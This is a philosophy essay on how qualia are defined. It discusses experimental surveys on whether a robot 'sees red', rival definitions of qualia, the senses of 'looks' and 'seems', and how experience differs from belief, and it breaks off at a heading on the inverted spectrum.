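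Critics of the robot study have mostly focused on the word "see". "Seeing red" can mean either having a certain visual experience or just using light to tell red things from others, as a machine with a camera can. If lay people understood the question in the second, informational sense, we cannot learn from their answers whether they think of seeing red as something felt. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, calls this the most prominent response to the study and argues that the evidence does not support it.

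Some of that evidence came from an experiment by Fiala, Arico and Nichols. They suspected that people had said "saw" because they had no other way to report that the robot had processed information about colour, so they let participants choose as many statements as seemed right, including that Jimmy "detected green", "saw green" and "located the green box". Only 7 of 25 people chose "saw green" for the robot, compared with 16 of 28 for a human called Timmy. But Sytsma pointed out in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that the figures for Timmy are strange, because only half the participants were willing to say that a normal human had detected green after he had picked out the green box. Something in the questionnaire was apparently putting people off.

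Sytsma ran the experiment again with blue as the target colour and 90 participants. For the robot, 42 per cent chose "saw blue", compared with 67.5 per cent for the human. In another version, he changed the phrase to "saw the blue box" to match the other options, and slightly more than half chose it for the robot. These results support a weaker form of the original finding. Many people will say that a robot sees, but fewer do when they can describe what it did in other ways.

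Careless reading does not seem to explain this result. Sytsma and Machery gave people a very poorly printed copy of the story to make them slow down and think, and most still said that Jimmy saw the colour. A large project to check the reliability of experimental philosophy also repeated the 2010 study, and Wyrwa reports that lay people were again more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

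In *No Problem*, a cross-cultural study, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) tried to remove the ambiguity by asking some participants whether the robot *experienced* red. The answers hardly changed. This is a strong reply to the critics only if "experience" has its philosophical meaning in everyday speech, and Sytsma and Fischer found that it usually doesn't. *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, their study of a large collection of texts, reports that outside academic writing the word mostly refers to knowledge, the sources of knowledge, or public events. Participants who agreed that the robot had experienced red may have meant only that it had come across something red, so the new question may not be much of an improvement.

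More recent work also suggests that wording matters. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four preregistered studies, with 719 participants in Britain, that described humans and machines as more or less sensitive to their surroundings. Participants ascribed more awareness to the more sensitive humans and machines alike. When they had to rate consciousness as well as awareness, however, the machines' awareness ratings levelled off. People may apply a mental word to machines freely until another word makes them think about what machines lack. This fits the ambiguity objection, although the studies did not ask about colour.

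Wyrwa's more general criticism is that philosophers apply the concept to many mental states besides pain and seeing red. To find out whether people have the concept, researchers would have to ask about all the others too, such as hearing, smelling and imagining, and about mental states that are not conscious. Only a consistent pattern across all of them would be good evidence that people have the concept or lack it.

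As Reuter recounts, Gray, Gray and Wegner had more than 1,200 people compare pairs of candidates, such as a frog and a fetus, and say which was more capable of a given state. Hunger, fear, pain and pleasure formed one group, and planning and memory another. This resembles the philosophers' division, but the list did not include seeing colours. Weisman and colleagues later asked each participant about a single candidate, such as a beetle or a robot, and a wide range of states. They found three groups instead of two, and seeing was grouped with remembering and choosing, not with hunger and pain. "See" is as ambiguous in this study as in the others, but two quite different methods have now separated seeing from pain.

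Pain and seeing red do not seem to belong to one category that everybody already uses. Schwitzgebel could accept this, because his definition only requires that people find the category once they have seen the examples. The robot study showed participants no examples. Peressini's experiment came closer by explaining to participants what an "experiencer" is, and they then seemed to notice the phenomenal side of experience. Wyrwa discounts this result because the instructions gave people a new concept instead of revealing one they already had. That is a serious flaw for Wyrwa's purposes but mildly encouraging for Schwitzgebel's, since it suggests that people can learn the concept quickly.

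The surveys are a bigger problem for Block's joke, since someone who has to ask about qualia may just be a normal speaker of English. In *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, Ozdemir (2022) goes further and asks why we should believe in phenomenal consciousness at all if so few people find it intuitive. This challenges anyone whose only argument for it is that everybody finds it obvious. But people could have headaches that hurt, and see red skies, without ever having thought of the two as examples of the same thing.

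### What the stricter definitions add

Some philosophers go beyond listing examples and say what sort of property a quale is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye distinguishes four uses of the word "qualia". In the broadest, it refers to phenomenal character, or to the introspectible qualities that make it up.

The word "qualia" is also used for properties of sense-data. Tye explains this use with a painting of a dalmatian. A viewer can notice that the painting represents a dog, and also notice the colours and shapes of the blobs of paint. On the sense-datum theory, having a visual experience is rather like looking at an inner, non-physical picture, and qualia are the features of that picture that correspond to the paint. Tye ascribes this use to C. I. Lewis, though it is debatable whether Lewis thought of the given in this way.

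A third group of writers take qualia to be intrinsic features of the experience itself, rather than of an inner picture. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else. In Kind's example, an object's mass is intrinsic but its weight is not, since weight depends on gravity. Visual qualia in this sense are open to introspection, can vary while the experience continues to represent the same things, and are wholly responsible for its phenomenal character. They might be physical. Tye thinks this has become perhaps the most common use of the word, and he lists Nagel, Peacocke and Block among those who believe in such qualia. These writers may think it evident that such qualia exist. Joseph Levine, quoted in *Scents and Sensibilia*, writes that the reddishness of a visual experience "certainly seems to be the paradigm of an intrinsic property".

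The most restricted use adds that qualia are non-physical and ineffable, and that whoever has them cannot be wrong about them. Tye associates this use with Dennett, but *Quining Qualia* gives a slightly different list. In the tradition Dennett attacks, qualia are ineffable, intrinsic, private, and directly apprehensible in consciousness.

Dennett uses "ineffable" to mean that nobody can tell another person exactly how something tastes to her at the moment, however eloquent she is. Tradition explains this partly by the claim that qualia are intrinsic, which Dennett takes to imply that they are simple and so have no parts to describe. They are private because no test of behaviour or physiology could compare one person's qualia with another's. They are directly apprehensible because a person is acquainted with them just by having the experience. Dennett gives three versions of this last idea,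 then adds "whatever that means". Direct acquaintance with qualia is not quite the same as being unable to make a mistake about them. Dennett does not include "non-physical" on his list.

To show what is supposed to be special about these properties, Dennett imagines a winery replacing its tasters with a machine. Someone pours a sample into a funnel, and sensors and a computer produce a chemical analysis with a comment such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". The machine might be more accurate and consistent than any human taster. Most people will still feel that it never enjoys what we enjoy when we drink wine. Anyone who shares this intuition, Dennett says, believes in qualia in the sense he wants to demolish.

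Someone who denies that the machine tastes wine does not seem committed to all four conditions. Suppose she believes that tasting wine is a particular kind of brain activity, and that nothing made of sensors and chips has it. She would then agree that the machine tastes nothing, whatever comments it printed. But she could also believe that neuroscientists will one day describe the taste completely and compare it between drinkers, in which case it is neither ineffable nor private. Asking about the machine is still a good way to find out whether someone thinks that sorting and describing wines is enough for tasting them.

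Dennett expects readers to object that nobody needs such an extravagant notion, and he considers a milder definition that Sydney Shoemaker gave in 1982. Shoemaker defines qualia as the qualitative or phenomenal features that make sense experiences qualitatively similar or different, as distinct from similar in what they represent. Dennett asks what "phenomenal" means here. The physiological properties of his visual states have nothing to do with what those states represent, but Shoemaker excludes them because introspection does not reveal them. But introspection does reveal that some of Dennett's visual states tend to make him think about going to bed, and he wonders whether this tendency is a phenomenal property.

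Shoemaker could reply that seeing a dim lamp and seeing a white pillow might both make someone think of bed, though the two look nothing alike, so qualitative resemblance does not consist in this tendency. This reply works, but only for someone who can already tell qualitative resemblance from other kinds. The definition uses the word "qualitatively" to explain qualitative features, so it too relies on examples, perhaps of two reds that look alike and a green that doesn't.

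Frank Jackson, also in 1982, defined qualia quite differently, as features of bodily sensations and some perceptual experiences that no amount of purely physical information includes. He did not require them to be simple or private. But a physicalist cannot consistently say that there are qualia in this sense, even if she is sure that her head hurts. Jackson argued that qualia in this sense exist, partly by using the Mary thought experiment.

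| Definition | What has the property | What it assumes | Who can accept that there are such properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| By example (Schwitzgebel) | Aches, images, dreams and similar states | That one obvious feature unites the examples | Almost anyone, including Frankish |
| Phenomenal character | Experiences | That there is something it is like to have them | Dualists, most physicalists and representationalists, but not strong illusionists |
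| Properties of sense-data | Non-physical objects of awareness | The sense-datum theory, in its later form | Sense-datum theorists |
| Intrinsic and non-representational | Experiences | That features independent of content fix phenomenal character | Block and others, including some physicalists, but not representationalists such as Tye |
| Intrinsic, non-physical, ineffable and incorrigible | Experiences | That physics omits them and their owner cannot be wrong about them | Some dualists |
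| Qualitative resemblance (Shoemaker) | Sense experiences | That we can tell this resemblance from resemblance in content | Many physicalists and functionalists, but not Dennett |
| What physical information omits (Jackson) | Bodily sensations and some perceptual experiences | That a complete physical account would be incomplete | Only opponents of physicalism |
| Ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible (Dennett) | A subject's mental states | All four conditions | Defenders of the traditional conception |

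### How both sides can be right

Suppose a woman and a man both have headaches. She says that there are obviously qualia, meaning that their headaches feel like something. He says that there are no qualia, meaning that every feature of a headache can be described physically. If headaches do feel like something and physicalism is true, both of them are right. They could also both be right if representationalism is true and he meant instead that no headache has a phenomenal character independent of what it represents.

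Separating the senses exposes some bad arguments, though it does not show which of these theories is true. An opponent of physicalism cannot point out that her head hurts, add that qualia are by definition what physics leaves out, and conclude that physicalism is false, because the first step uses the broad sense of "qualia" and the second uses Jackson's. Similarly, a skeptic about qualia cannot argue that nobody's head hurts because science has no place for private and ineffable properties.

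Even when the two definitions are kept separate, two people who both accept that headaches have phenomenal character can disagree about whether that character is intrinsic. Levine thinks the reddishness of an experience at least seems intrinsic, while Tye and Harman think reflection on experience reveals no such intrinsic quality. They cannot settle this by agreeing to use different words, because they are making incompatible claims about the same experiences.

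Philosophers also disagree about whether the broad sense is as modest as it looks. In *Quining diet qualia*, Frankish (2012) calls the traditional conception "classic" qualia and the watered-down version "diet" qualia. He argues that once we remove the claims that qualia are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective, nothing phenomenal remains to be explained, so the diet version has no content of its own. Schwitzgebel's lists are probably the best answer available, because they identify the states to consider without using any of the three claims. But Frankish can accept the lists, so they do not settle whether the feature that unites the examples is what realists had in mind.

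Dennett is hard to place because part of his objection is tactical and concerns only vocabulary. He grants that conscious experience is real and has properties, and that when something seems one way to a person rather than another, some property of something happening in that person explains why. A defender of the broad sense might reply that this is all she meant by "qualia". Dennett would say that she should then stop using the word, because people will hear the old meaning in it. He thinks his fellow materialists were wrong to offer to explain other people's qualia and should have asked "What qualia?" instead.

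Dennett also rejects the way people usually arrive at the broad sense. They take a headache or a sip of orange juice, set aside its causes and its effects on what the person believes and does, and suppose that what remains is how it feels or tastes. Dennett denies that anything remains. A defender of qualia thinks that we can single out the taste and ask whether it is the same today as it was yesterday, and that this is more than asking whether the drinker reacts to it in the same way. She need not think that the taste could exist without its causes and effects.

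## What "the ways things seem" can mean

Dennett begins *Quining Qualia* by remarking that "qualia" is an unfamiliar word for something that could not be more familiar, "the ways things seem to us". He asks the reader to look at a glass of milk at sunset. The way the milk looks to her is the quale of her visual experience at that moment. The way it tastes to her and the way it sounds to her as she swallows are also qualia. Dennett writes that even if the universe were an illusion produced by Descartes' evil demon, the illusion would be made of qualia for the person who had it.

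"Quining Qualia" argues that there are no qualia, although its opening definition of them as "the ways things seem to us" sounds sympathetic by itself. The verb "to quine" comes from a satirical dictionary of philosophers' names and means to deny resolutely that something real or significant exists or matters. Dennett says he is serious. He grants that experiences have properties, but denies that any of these is special in the ways philosophers have claimed, such as being ineffable or private. In later work he also denied that there is any "real seeming" apart from judging.

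Dennett's opening words therefore describe the idea he is about to attack, but in terms its defenders would accept, so they ought to be a good neutral starting point. However, "seem" can also describe things that don't sound much like qualia. Milk can seem pink in the evening light, which does sound like a quale, but it can also seem to have gone off, and it can seem that the shop has run out of it.

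### Three uses of "looks"

Roderick Chisholm distinguished three uses of "seem", "appear" and "look" in 1957, and Frank Jackson adopted a modified version of the distinction in *Perception* (1977). *The Phenomenal Use of 'Look' and Perceptual Representation* (Brogaard 2014) surveys the debate that followed.

In the *epistemic* use, a speaker reports a conclusion that she draws or is inclined to draw from evidence. On Jackson's account, someone who sees thunderclouds and says that it looks as if it is about to rain means that what she can see supports this prediction. The evidence need not be visual, since people who have been listening to the radio also say that it looks as if the government will be re-elected. Brogaard offers a test for this use, in which a listener hears a flood warning and says, "It looks like we ought to evacuate." If she is rational, it will no longer look that way to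 her once the station announces that the warning was a hoax.

In the *comparative* use, a speaker says that something looks the way certain other things look, and usually leaves her hearers to work out the conditions under which those things look that way. Breckenridge's *The Meaning of ‘Look’* (2007) takes an example from Jackson about a man a thousand yards away. If someone says the man's head looks like a dot, she probably means that it looks the way a dot looks from close up. If she says it looks like a woman's head, she means that it looks the way a woman's head looks at that distance.

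Chisholm called the remaining use "noncomparative", and Jackson called his version of it *phenomenal*. A patient tells his oculist that the letters on the chart "now appear to run together", although both of them know they don't. He is reporting how the chart appears to him, without believing, or being inclined to believe, that it is that way. The same is true of someone who says that the two Müller-Lyer lines look unequal when she has just measured them. Jackson thought we could use "look" in this way only with words for colour, shape and distance. He would not count a colleague's looking tired as a phenomenal look, even if she looks tired because the skin under her eyes looks dark.

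A woman cooking with her back to the window notices a pink glow on the kitchen wall and says, "It looks as if the sky is red tonight." This is the epistemic use of "looks". If her son then admits that he has put a red scarf over the lamp, it no longer looks to her as if the sky is red, though the wall looks as pink as before. A blind neighbour who hears people in the street admiring the sunset could equally well say that the sky seems to be red. Neither woman is describing how the sky looks to her, because neither sees it.

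The walker outside sees the sky and says it looks red. If she means this comparatively, she means that it looks to her the way red things look, perhaps in daylight. This is a claim about her experience, but it doesn't specify how red things look to her. If her colour qualia were inverted relative to a friend's, both could truthfully say the same thing, since the sky would look to each of them the way red things look to that person. The comparison locates her quale among others, which is all C. I. Lewis thought any description of a quale could do.

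She may also mean that the sky looks *this* way to her, regardless of what she concludes about it or what else looks the same. This is the phenomenal sense, and she names a quale only when she uses it. Dennett must be using "seem" in this sense if his phrase is to introduce qualia.

It can be hard to say what the phenomenal use reports. *How Things Look* opens with the question of what colour a white wall looks in the pinkish light of late afternoon. Both "white" and "pinkish" seem good answers, since nobody would think someone had painted the wall pink, yet a painter would need some pink to depict it. Dennett's glass of milk presents the same difficulty. White milk in pink light may have a look of its own, different from that of pink milk in white light, which neither "white" nor "pink" describes well. If so, we can't simply say that the milk looks white in the epistemic use and pink in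 the phenomenal use.

### Whether the phenomenal use is needed

According to Brogaard, Michael Thau and Alex Byrne have suggested that every use of "look" may be comparative, even when the sentence states no comparison. A sentence's grammar is a poor guide to whether it is comparative. "Michael Vick looks unwell but ready to go" does not contain the word "like", but it could well mean that he looks like someone who is ill and like someone who is ready to play. "The sky looks red" might be comparative in the same way. Tye counts Byrne and Thau as siding with Chisholm, so perhaps they object mainly to Jackson's narrow phenomenal sense and could accept a broader noncomparative one.

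Breckenridge argues that we have no good reason to recognize any sense but the comparative one in descriptions of how things visually appear. He therefore rejects the epistemic sense too. If "John looks American to Mary" could mean that Mary is inclined to believe that John is American, we should be able to hear a contradiction in "John looks American to Mary, but she isn't inclined to believe that he is," and Breckenridge hears none. He suggests that we expect people to believe their eyes, as they usually do, and mistake this expectation for part of what the sentence means.

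He also gives a counterexample to the idea that "it looks as if it is about to rain" just means that we have visual evidence of rain. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of bird. Whenever birds of one kind fill the sky, it is about to rain, unless they are magpies, in which case it is not. We know that one kind is an exception, but not which. A sky full of magpies then gives us excellent visual evidence that it is about to rain, but in one sense it doesn't look as if it is about to rain.

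H. H. Price argued that the phenomenal use of "looks" cannot reduce to an inclination to believe. If the setting sun looks oval to me, I may be inclined to believe that it is oval rather than square because it looks oval. This explanation is informative, so "looks" must mean something other than the inclination it explains. The argument is good, but it doesn't help against someone who favours the comparative reading, because "it looks the way oval things look" would explain the inclination just as well.

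Chisholm replies to the comparative reading with the sentence "Yellow things look yellow in daylight." Read comparatively, it means that yellow things look the way yellow things look, which is trivial. But the sentence also seems to have an informative reading. Brogaard adds that Jackson's Mary, in her black-and-white room, knew the trivial claim but did not know that yellow things looked yellow in the other sense. A defender of the comparative reading could answer that Mary knew that yellow things look a certain way but didn't know which way. We could then describe her ignorance without a second meaning of "look".

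Brogaard also points out that a comparison needs something to compare. "John looks like Michael Jackson" means that there is some way Michael Jackson looks and that John looks that way too. This analysis leaves "looks that way" unexplained. This reply is more persuasive because it shows that comparing looks presupposes ways of looking, though it does not prove that English has a special phenomenal sense of "look".

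Breckenridge could agree. One of his basic examples is "Patch looks that way", where Patch is a patch of colour and "that way" refers directly to a way of looking. On his account, the sentence describes an event of looking in which Patch is the stimulus, somebody is the experiencer, and the way is a property of the event. He thinks this supports a version of the adverbial theory, the family of views that includes Ducasse's "sensing bluely". So even if "look" has only one meaning, the walker can point upwards and say "it looks that way" without comparing the sky with anything. The dispute is about what a verb means, and whether qualia exist in the broad sense does not depend on the outcome.

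In 1953, G. E. Moore argued that "looks" must have several senses, because the same object can look both small and immense, as a distant mountain might, although nothing can be both. *Variation and change in appearances* argues that this inference is unsound, and that we need another explanation of why some appearances conflict and others do not.

Jackson thought that the phenomenal use supported the sense-datum theory. He argued that we are directly aware only of things that are the way they seem. Since physical objects often are not the way they seem, he concluded that we are directly aware of mental objects that really have the colours and shapes that appear to us. Lee (2024) still defends the theory in *A Theory of Sense-Data*, arguing that to have a perceptual experience is to be acquainted with private items that have all the properties they appear to have. But we can accept the phenomenal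 use without accepting the theory, because Jackson's conclusion also requires what Howard Robinson calls the Phenomenal Principle, that whenever something appears to have a quality, the person is aware of something that does have it. But when the letters on the chart appear to the oculist's patient to run together, few people would conclude that other letters, in his mind, really are running together.

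### How it is with you, and how the thing appears

"How something looks to you" is ambiguous even in the phenomenal use, as M. G. F. Martin pointed out in *Setting Things before the Mind* (1998). It can mean how it is with you when you are looking at the thing, or how the thing then appears to be. Crane uses this distinction to criticize Dennett, who adopts the first reading without argument by treating the ways things seem as supposed properties of experiences. Representationalists such as Lycan and Dretske adopt the second reading and identify qualia with properties that experience represents things as having.

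Dennett's example shows how easy it is to slip from one reading to the other. He calls the way the milk looks the "subjective visual quality of the glass of milk", but in the same sentence he identifies this quality of the glass with a quality of the viewer's experience, its quale.

For the sky, the second reading is more natural. If someone asks the walker how the sky looks, she will say "red", which is how the sky appears to be. If someone asks her to ignore the sky and report how it is with *her*, she may well look at the sky again, and the argument that experience is transparent starts from this observation. The two readings still differ. Suppose she puts on pink-tinted glasses under a white sky. The sky then appears pink, so the way it appears is inaccurate. How it is with her is neither accurate nor inaccurate, at least on the first reading, because describing it does not yet attribute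 anything to the sky.

Martin begins his paper with an example from hearing. In a crowded room, you may hear exactly where a speaker's voice is coming from while you watch her lips, but lose track of its location when you look away. He offers this as an observation about what it is like to listen to someone. But to describe the difference, you have to talk about the voice, which seemed to come from a particular place and then from nowhere in particular. So at least some of what we say about what an experience is like seems to be about how things appear to be.

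The two readings are harder to separate for a headache. Someone with a headache can partly describe how her head seems to be, perhaps by saying that something is throbbing behind her left eye, and this may be inaccurate if the trouble is really in her neck muscles. But it is difficult to say what would have to be true of her head for the *hurting* to be accurate, beyond the fact that it hurts. Unlike a white sky that looks pink, a head that feels as though it hurts really is as it seems. If pain represents damage, as representationalists suggest, a headache without damage would be a kind of illusion, but most sufferers would still insist that the headache was real.

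Taste falls somewhere in between, so it is useful to ask, as Crane does, whether someone's first taste of retsina teaches her about the wine or about an experience. No lesson or label could have taught her what she learned, but that doesn't mean it must be about the experience. People might be able to know some of a wine's own properties only by drinking it, and its taste seems to be one of them.

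Dennett's breakfast orange juice is an awkward case for this answer. It tastes much less sweet to him after some pancake and maple syrup than it did at the first sip, and after some coffee it tastes roughly as it did at first, though the juice itself has not changed. Someone who thinks the taste belongs to the juice has to say either that the juice appeared less sweet than it was at one of the sips, or that it has one taste for people who have just had syrup and another for people who haven't. It is simpler to say that the drinker's experience changed. But a change in how the juice appears to him is also a change in his experience, so the example is compatible with both readings.

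Paul Boghossian suggested to Martin that we could avoid the ambiguity by defining qualia more strictly, as those non-representational properties of the mind that make a difference to what it is like to be someone. To find out whether there are any, we could ask whether two people might represent everything in the same way and yet differ in what it is like to be them. Martin replies in a note that we can't apply this test until we know that the two people represent everything in the same way, and to settle that, we must consider what properties things appear to them to have. This raises again the problem of what someone should attend to when we ask her to attend to the quality of her experience.

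### Seeming that something is so

We can say "it seems that the sky is red", but not "it looks that the sky is red". Brogaard discusses Benj Hellie's proposal that this difference is deep, and that "look" applies to properties while "seem" applies to propositions. She thinks the difference is only an irregularity in the verb, since we say both "it looks as if" and "it seems as if". Byrne (2024) accepts the usual grammatical account of "seem" and "appear" but finds "look" trickier. He also notes that "The tomato seems red to me" can describe a perceptual state.

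The point of grammar matters here because Dennett's word was "seem". If the way things seem to the walker is *that the sky is red*, then what seems to her is the same thing that she might believe, hope or doubt. Wilfrid Sellars developed a similar idea in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He imagined John, who sells neckties and has learned his colour words in daylight. After electric lighting is installed in his shop, John tells a friend that a tie is green, but when the friend takes it outside, it is blue. After several such mistakes, John learns to say indoors that a tie *looks* green. On Sellars's analysis, John's experience still involves the claim that the tie is green. He would endorse that claim if he said that he *saw* that the tie was green, but he withholds his endorsement when he says "looks", and he does not need to have discovered a new kind of object, a green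 appearance, to do so.

On this account, nobody could understand "looks green" without first understanding "is green". In *'Looks Red' and Dangerous Talk*, Smart (1995) is similarly irritated by philosophers who explain "is red" in terms of "looks red".

Sellars's proposal resembles, but differs from, what Price called the "safety-first" use of "appears", in which a speaker protects herself against the charge of being mistaken. Breckenridge objects that if "the patch looks red" tentatively asserted that the patch is red, it would be contradictory to say "the patch looks red, but it's not." When John says that the tie looks green, he asserts nothing about its real colour, even tentatively, so he can add that it is blue.

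The blind neighbour who hears people talking about a red sky may, like John, entertain a claim about a colour and refuse to endorse it, but the sky doesn't look red to her. So there is more to looking red or green than an attitude to a proposition, which we could describe without mentioning a quale. Sellars accepted that a visual experience involves something besides the claim. *The Multiple Contents of Experience* defends this two-part analysis, on which experiences have a distinct phenomenal content in addition to their representational contents. The unendorsed claim explains what John is doing when he says "looks", and the phenomenal content explains the difference between the walker and her neighbour.

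In epistemology, Michael Huemer uses "it seems that *p*" to report a distinct attitude, which someone has when *p* strikes her as true. This attitude is neither belief nor an inclination to believe. Huemer holds that it gives her some justification for believing *p*, unless she has reason to doubt it. Seemings can involve memory or reasoning as well as perception, as when it seems to someone that she locked the door this morning or that there is a gap in a proof. Chris Tucker, who also thinks that seemings justify beliefs, distinguishes them from the sensations that often accompany them. A sailor and a tourist might have the same colour sensations when they look at the same sky, though it seems only to the sailor that a storm is coming.

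Swapping two names for the same person is an inconclusive test of whether "look" and "seem" are attitude verbs, like "hope". Lois Lane can hope that Superman loves her without hoping that Clark Kent does. Likewise, it can look to Lana Lang as if Superman is flying by without looking to her as if Clark Kent is. This similarity appears to support treating "look" and "seem" as attitude verbs. But Kathrin Glüer explains the second case by pointing out that Superman and Clark Kent do not look alike, so changing the name changes the look that the sentence describes. Brogaard adds that we cannot always swap names after "according to the Sherlock Holmes stories" either, and that phrase does not report anybody's attitude.

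Brogaard gives a more direct reason for distinguishing seemings from experiences. Someone who sees a hen with 57 specks may have an experience of a hen with 57 specks, but it does not seem to her that the hen has 57 until she counts them. One could object that her experience is *of* a hen with 57 specks but does not present any exact number. The example still counts against the view that we could completely describe how the hen looks by listing what seems to the viewer to be the case. It might seem to her only that there is a speckled hen in front of her, and the same would be true if the specks were larger and fewer, though the hen would then look different.

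### Completing the phrase

If Huemer and Tucker are right about seemings, then "how things seem to us" has one legitimate meaning on which it refers to a class of propositional attitudes. A writer who defines qualia by Dennett's phrase and then contrasts them with propositional attitudes may therefore have defined qualia as propositional attitudes.

Specifying the phenomenal use excludes the woman in the kitchen and her blind neighbour, but a philosopher might accept that use and still hold that the sky's looking red to the walker consists in its striking her, visually, that the sky is red. So we also have to say that "way" means a manner of appearing, not something that appears to be true. Chisholm's definition in *Perceiving* separates the two. Someone perceives a thing to be red if the thing is red, it appears to her in some way, she takes it to be red, and she has adequate evidence for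 doing so. How the thing appears and what she takes it to be are separate conditions, and the first is stated without a "that" clause.

Martin's ambiguity also affects the contrast between experience and belief. If a quale is how it is with the walker, it is a property of her state, and we can ask whether a belief could have it. If a quale is how the sky appears to be, it is the quality red, which also figures in her belief that the sky is red. The difference must then lie in how she is related to that quality, since in experience she sees the sky as red and in belief she only thinks of it as red.

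Qualia, then, are the ways things look, taste, feel and otherwise appear to our senses, apart from anything we take to be true. This definition allows for states that combine an appearance with taking something to be true. According to Tye in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seeing that a computer is missing is one such state. Like anger about a burglary, it has a quale only through the experience it contains. But the definition separates appearing from taking to be true only as concepts. Someone who accepts it could still argue that the sky appearing red to the walker is the same thing as some part of her mind taking it to be red.

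## How an experience differs from a belief

If the sky's appearing red to the walker is the same thing as some part of her mind taking it to be red, her experience should have the features of a belief. To test this, we need to know what those features are, and whether an experience can change while the belief stays the same, or the other way round. Suppose the walker sees the red sky, believes that it is red, hopes the red will last until she reaches the top of the hill, and fears that it means smoke.

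### The parts of a propositional attitude

A walker may believe that the sky is red, hope that it will stay red, and fear that something is burning. Each of these states has a subject (the walker), an attitude (believing, hoping or fearing) and a proposition (what she believes, hopes or fears). Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. Her husband may also believe that the sky is red, which changes only the subject. The attitude changes if she only fears that something is burning, then meets a fire engine and comes to believe it.

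Bertrand Russell often gets the credit for the term "propositional attitude", according to *Propositional Attitudes*. In a 1918 lecture in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, he considered using the word "attitudes" for verbs such as "believe" and "wish", but decided it was too psychological. He suggested "propositional verbs" instead because, for all he knew, the universe contained things that were not minds but had the same logical form. He soon changed his mind. Milkov, in *Russell’s Conception of Propositional Attitudes in Relation to Pragmatism*, finds the term in Russell's essay "On Propositions" (1919), with memory, expectation and desire as examples.

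By then Russell doubted that anyone stands in a relation to a proposition. Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, but she does not. If the object of his belief were a single thing, Desdemona's love for Cassio, the world would have to contain a love that does not exist. Russell had once believed in propositions, but in 1918 he called them "curious shadowy things" and said that they were obviously nothing. He thought that Othello's belief must contain Desdemona, Cassio and loving, but not the proposition that they make up. He admitted that he could not say how the three fit together. So when Russell introduced the name, he had already rejected the analysis it suggests. Many later philosophers accept that analysis, but we need only the fact that troubled Russell, that people can believe what is false.

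Russell also contrasted belief with perception, which he thought goes "straight to the fact" and so cannot be mistaken. This contrast does not separate all experiences from beliefs, because it relies on a sense of "perceive" in which nobody can perceive what is not so. The oculist's patient has an experience when the letters on the chart appear to run together, but he does not perceive that they run together, because they don't.

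### A belief and a headache compared

The walker's belief is true if the sky is red and false if it is not. Her hope is neither true nor false, but it may be fulfilled or disappointed. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it in 1957 with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, since they should match the world, and hopes and desires are like the shopper's. The walker's fear combines the two, because she thinks there may be smoke and wants there not to be.

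A headache is not obviously true or false. It might still be inaccurate if it represents damage, as representationalists suggest, so we cannot use truth to separate headaches from beliefs without first rejecting their view. Direction of fit doesn't help much, because it mainly separates beliefs from desires, and both are propositional attitudes. The sufferer's desire for her headache to stop has a direction of fit, but that desire may be a separate state from the pain, since some patients who have taken morphine say that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it.

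A better test is whether the state requires concepts. Nobody can believe that the sky is red without concepts of the sky and of red, but a baby with colic can have a sore stomach without any concept of a stomach or of pain. The test is harder to apply to seeing. In an example from Tye's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone stares at a rose of an exact shade, red-17, and knows what it is like to see that shade while she is looking at it. If she is later shown red-17 and red-18, she cannot tell which one matches the rose, because human memory for colour is not fine enough. She has no lasting concept of red-17, though she saw it perfectly well. She probably had a temporary concept, which she could have expressed as "that shade", but she could form it only because she was already seeing the shade.

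Beliefs also combine to support new ones. If the walker believes that the sky is red and that a red evening sky means a fine morning, she can infer that tomorrow morning will be fine. A headache does not supply a premise in this way. The sufferer takes an aspirin because she believes that her head hurts and that aspirin helps, and these beliefs make her decision reasonable. People who are thinking well also revise their beliefs in response to evidence. The walker will stop believing that the sky is red if she learns that her glasses are tinted. Evidence does not remove a headache in this way, so the sufferer's head will still hurt after a doctor proves to her that nothing is wrong with it.

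Finally, duration separates a headache from a stored belief, but not from a passing thought. Beliefs can last for years without coming to mind. *Propositional Attitudes* calls such beliefs "standing" and gives the example of someone who believes, for most of his life, that a distant descendant of Hegel was born in Louisville, Kentucky. Even in a dreamless sleep, the walker will still believe that the sky was red. Her headache does not continue in the same way, even if it is there again when she wakes. But she also has *occurrent* attitudes, which are at work in her mind at a particular time, as when she looks up and thinks "it's red". A thought of that kind begins and ends much as a headache does.

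A headache is therefore best distinguished from a belief by the fact that a belief requires concepts and plays a role in inference, while a headache does neither. This holds for passing thoughts as well as standing beliefs, and it doesn't depend on whether pains represent anything. These differences are less decisive for the red sky, because seeing it gives the walker a reason to believe that it is red. A philosopher who thinks that seeing is a kind of believing will say that it gives her a reason because she has already begun to believe it.

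### Lines that look unequal

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of the same length with short fins at their ends. The fins of one line point back along it, like arrowheads, and the fins of the other spread outwards. The line with the spreading fins looks longer, and someone who sees the figure for the first time will probably believe that it is. If she then measures both lines with a ruler, she will change her mind, but they will still look unequal.

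Her belief has changed completely, but her experience has hardly changed. The illusion also illustrates the inferential role of beliefs. If she believed both that the lines were equal and that they were unequal, she would be contradicting herself and would have to give up one of those beliefs. But she can rationally believe that the lines are equal while they look unequal, and she has no reason to try to make them look equal.

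Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), suggest that there may be no better way to feel the difference between perceiving and thinking than to see the world in a way you know it isn't. One of their examples shows two columns of grey rectangles. All are equally light, but those on the left look lighter, even after the viewer learns that they aren't.

The reverse, where experience changes but belief stays the same, is also very common. As the sun sets, the sky passes through many shades of red, and the walker believes throughout that it is red. She may have more specific beliefs about some of the shades, such as that the sky is now the colour of a brick, but few people would have a separate belief about each one. So experience and belief can each change without the other. An experience might still contain some other belief-like state that changes whenever the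 experience does.

### An inverted spectrum

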